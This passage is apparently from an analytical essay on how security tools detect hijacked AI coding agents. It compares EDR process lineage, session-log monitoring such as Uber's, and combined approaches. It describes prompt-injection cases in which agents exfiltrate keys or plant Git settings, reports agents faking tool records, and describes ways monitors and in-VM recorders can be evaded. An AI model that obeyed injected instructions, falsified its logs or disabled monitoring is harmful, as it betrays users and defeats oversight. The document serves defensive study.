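Chris Corde, chief product officer of the security company SentinelOne, argues in Alspach (2026), *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*, that agents work inside their own platforms, where "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs". Corde wants security tools to look for "drift from intent", which happens when an agent starts doing things its user did not ask for. SentinelOne had announced a product for this a week earlier, which links the user's prompt to the actions that follow.

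Both companies sell endpoint security, and each company's diagnosis suits its products. Taken literally, Corde's claim is too strong, because Sophos recorded and blocked the programs that agents started. Alspach also quotes Corde describing Claude on a user's device as a virtual machine with the model effectively embedded in it. However, Claude Code runs as an ordinary process. Cowork does use a virtual machine, but the model runs on Anthropic's servers.

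A narrower version of the criticism holds up. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system for monitoring agents at Uber, which is a customer for such tools rather than a seller. They observe that EDR records an agent writing a file but not the prompt that led to it or the agent's reasoning. Rules like Sophos's can catch a hijacked agent when it does something dangerous in itself, but are much less useful when it sends an ordinary document to the wrong person.

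The older approach has better prospects on machines where no resident agent has made such behaviour normal. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Elastic, which also sells endpoint security, matched each stage of the attack to rules it already offered. This shows which rules were relevant, but not whether they would have stopped any of it. Still, the servers had no legitimate reason to collect credentials and move between clusters, whereas a developer's agent often has a legitimate reason to read a key.

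### Tracing an action back to the agent

A security tool has to identify which actions are an agent's before it can interpret the agent's behaviour. It can use process lineage to trace a program back to the agent, even when the agent launched the program through a shell.

Elastic (2026) has a rule, last updated on 25 November, that finds alerts from its other detections whose process descends from a known agent. Every five minutes it checks roughly the last nine minutes, and it raises a critical alert if at least two different detections have fired under the same agent process. The rule searches the whole chain of ancestors, which matters because agents mostly work through shells.

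Requiring two detections should remove many false alarms, but a persistent agent can trigger two without being compromised. When Codex switched utilities while downloading Python, it set off two different Sophos rules within three seconds. With equivalent detections, Elastic's rule would probably have raised a critical alert about a harmless installer. Elastic warns that builds and package installations can cause false positives.

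Other rules cover particular files. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* looks for agents that open credential files, keys, browser data or shell settings. This rule is relevant to outcome (a), in which the agent steals a secret, but an agent may need to read the same key for its work. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* looks for processes that change an agent's settings and have not recently been seen doing so.

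That second rule suits an attack in which ordinary malware edits the agent's settings. It is weaker against outcome (d), in which the agent changes its own standing instructions, because the agent may be the process that normally edits those files. If the rule fires and the agent made the change, Elastic tells analysts to check the user's recent prompts for signs of an injection, which the process records cannot show.

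Lineage can also point to the wrong agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested software that finds unapproved agents on company computers, and the researchers used an AI coding agent to run the tests. In the first run, the test started a tool server, and the software attributed it to the coding agent. The coding agent was the server's ancestor, but it was part of the laboratory equipment, not the behaviour under test. A similar confusion can arise in Cursor, which is both an agent and an editor, because a command that a developer types in the editor's terminal can have the same ancestor as a command from the agent.

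### Finding out what the user wanted

Even perfect process lineage shows only which process acted. Suppose Claude Code reads a cloud key and connects to the cloud provider on two laptops. On one, it is publishing a new version of a website at the developer's request, while on the other it is changing the site because of hostile instructions in a repository. The process trees can be identical. Elastic had this difficulty with the background services it traced to Claude Code, and recommends recording both the innocent and the hostile explanation when the evidence supports both. It also advises against closing severe alerts just because a trusted agent was responsible.

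The agent's session log contains some of the missing information. Li, Hu and colleagues built a sensor that reads the logs of Cursor, Cline and Claude Code every hour and reconstructs each session, including the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. One language model screens the sessions and passes doubtful ones to a second, which examines them more closely and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policy. If a user asked for a summary of a support ticket and the agent read a private key, the log would show the mismatch.

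In a benchmark of 302 tasks, Uber's system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. Three competing systems each caught between 8 and 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. Uber's system did worst on abuse of permissions, where it caught one of five attacks. That category matters a great deal here because a hijacked agent usually misuses permissions it already has.

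There were no false alarms in 260 trials, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Uber's system handles more than 10,000 sessions a day, so that rate would produce about 115 false alarms daily. In production, analysts judged 49% of the alerts to be false and another 17% to be correct detections of harmless activity, mostly security testing. The remaining 34% were true positives, most often exposed credentials.

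Exposed credentials had often left the company before an hourly check found them. Li, Hu and colleagues therefore added a filter that runs before the agent sends a prompt and blocks text resembling a secret. Of 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. The filter works because passwords and keys have recognisable patterns, which a hijacked agent's instructions usually lack.

Other companies are collecting similar records. Elastic Security Labs described capturing 13 million tool calls, mostly for analysts to search. It also reports a smaller experiment in which one of its analysts searched 7,454 turns from personal agent sessions, and one session in seven needed review. The agent's reasoning was more informative than the user's prompt. That rate of review may be manageable for one person, but at Uber's volume it would mean more than 1,400 sessions a day.

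A session log is also the agent's own account of what happened. Some coding agents can rewrite their transcripts, and OpenAI's agents faked some tool records during the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Even an accurate log can be incomplete. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent running a helper script that uploads the user's private keys. The log shows one successful command, but not the files the script opened or the server it contacted.

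### Connecting the request to the action

Researchers have tried to connect process records, which don't show why an agent acted, with session logs, which leave out details of what it did. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) captures the decrypted messages between an agent and its model, and uses the kernel to record what the agent's programs do. It links the two streams by following process lineage, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and matching file names, addresses or commands in the reply to those in the later action. A second language model then reviews the combined record.

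Zheng and colleagues tested prompt injection once, using project documentation that directed an agent to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent read a system file containing account names and sent it to an outside server. They reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a reviewing model judged that the agent's actions did not fit its task. Their software slowed three development tasks by an average of 2.9%. One successful case shows that the method can work, but not how often it would miss an attack or flag an uncompromised agent. The reviewing model also reads text that an attacker may have written.

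Bühler and colleagues used fixed rules instead of a reviewing model to detect hostile behaviour. They ran Codex on five tasks, each with a skill that contained a hostile instruction, and recorded every program, file and connection. The agent carried out the hostile behaviour in 18 of 25 runs, and the rules detected it in 14 of those 18. The rules raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without such behaviour, including the 7 where the agent did not follow the hostile instruction.

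All four misses came from the same task, in which the agent added an attacker's address to the project's Git settings. The change was inside the workspace and would do harm only if somebody later sent code to that address. It therefore resembles outcome (b), in which the developer's editor later runs a planted file. A rule against such changes could catch it, but would also flag developers who add new addresses for legitimate reasons.

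The same study suggests that Corde's "drift from intent" will be hard to use as an alarm. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test in all three attempts. In 16 of them (18%), at least one attempt included activity unrelated to the task, such as contacting an irrelevant web service or exploring nearby folders, even though no attacker was involved. A tool that treated every departure from the request as suspicious would therefore flag much ordinary behaviour.

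A check that relies on the recorded request would also miss attacks like Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which that request came from the attacker. A rule against sending cloud credentials to unknown servers does not depend on the request, which is a good argument for Sophos's decision to keep its strictest rules.

### Security products that change by themselves

To tune its rules, a security team must be able to tell which ones are working. Prinos and Brush, who work for the security testing company Horizon3.ai, found this difficult with Microsoft Defender XDR, a leading commercial product. They let two AI agents choose its settings while an automated attacker, also from Horizon3.ai, repeatedly broke into an eight-machine test network. Both agents were working for the defenders as intended, but the same measurement problems apply to rules about compromised agents.

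One rule was meant to block credential theft from Windows memory. The attacker attempted such theft 370 times, and the rule fired 55 times. Prinos and Brush found that the programs that triggered it were mostly ordinary Windows processes, not the attacker's tools. A team that looked only at the totals might have concluded that the rule stopped 15% of the attempts. Microsoft also limits how often it reports repeated events from the same process, so the rule could have caught some attacks without recording them.

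The agents' rules accounted for about 1% of the recorded blocks. Nearly all the others came from Defender's autonomous response, which Microsoft controls and whose decisions customers cannot inspect. Its blocks rose from 111 to 991 between two baseline tests run with the same settings in May 2026. Prinos and Brush suspect that accumulated alerts from earlier tests contributed, since clearing them between later tests lowered the counts. They tested one network, one attacker and one product, so other products may be more stable.

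The autonomous response worked mainly by restricting a user account. On a developer's laptop, the agent normally uses the developer's own account, so restricting that account could also interrupt the developer's work.

### What isolation hides

An agent's actions are easier to distinguish from the user's when the agent runs in a separate environment, which is partly why Fishbein recommends a container or virtual machine. But a virtual machine also prevents endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools from monitoring the agent, as Anthropic told Cowork's corporate customers.

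When an agent runs inside a virtual machine, the laptop's EDR can trace process lineage only as far as the virtual machine. If the agent runs a test inside it, or collects every password it can find there, EDR receives none of the process or file records its rules need. It may still record the virtual machine's network connections and changes to shared folders, but not which program inside caused them. In Cowork's later design, the agent's main loop runs on the laptop, where EDR can observe it, but the code the agent runs remains hidden.

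Administrators can collect event logs from Cowork afterwards, but these only partly solve the problem. Anthropic notes that when a hostile tool result causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds some delay and misses some attacks.

Activity inside a virtual machine can still be monitored. Bühler and colleagues ran their agents in microVMs and recorded system calls from inside. They found no significant slowdown, although their test could only have detected a large one. A vendor could send such records to a company's EDR as they were made. The recorder would share a kernel with the agent, so an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine could switch the recorder off, but the company would still have the records already sent.

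Until products offer this, a company that runs an agent in a virtual machine loses some detection but firmly limits what the agent can reach. That is usually a good trade, because few alerts about agents have turned out to be real attacks. The decision is harder for companies whose regulators or customers require them to monitor every endpoint.

### An experiment with honest twins

An idea from *Detecting Shadow AI* could help settle the dispute between Sophos and SentinelOne. To make sure their detector recognised AI agents and not just busy scripts, the researchers created "behavioural twins" that ran the same scripts with the same process trees, connections and timing, but contacted ordinary web services instead of language models.

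For compromised agents, each pair of twin sessions would include the same action, taken for different reasons. A developer would ask the agent to upload a report to a certain service in one session, and hostile text in a repository would cause the same upload in the other. The researchers would also include hijackings that involved plainly dangerous actions, such as decrypting browser passwords, because Sophos expects its rules to catch these.

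The researchers would run each session with ordinary EDR, then add lineage rules, session logs and finally a link between the two. They would have to run each arrangement with and without a virtual machine. Because commercial products can change within days, they should test the arrangements at the same time and record which rule caused each alert.

The experiment would need far more honest sessions than existing benchmarks contain. To show with 95% confidence that a tool raises fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 sessions, the researchers would need to run it on about 30,000 honest sessions and get no false alarms. Uber processes that many sessions in three days, so a large company could supply them, provided that someone checked that they were honest.

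If tuned EDR found most of the hijackings at that rate, companies would have little reason to buy a separate product for agents. If telling the twins apart required the linked records, Corde would be right about what ordinary EDR lacks, and companies would have to decide whether the extra detections justified storing their developers' conversations with agents.
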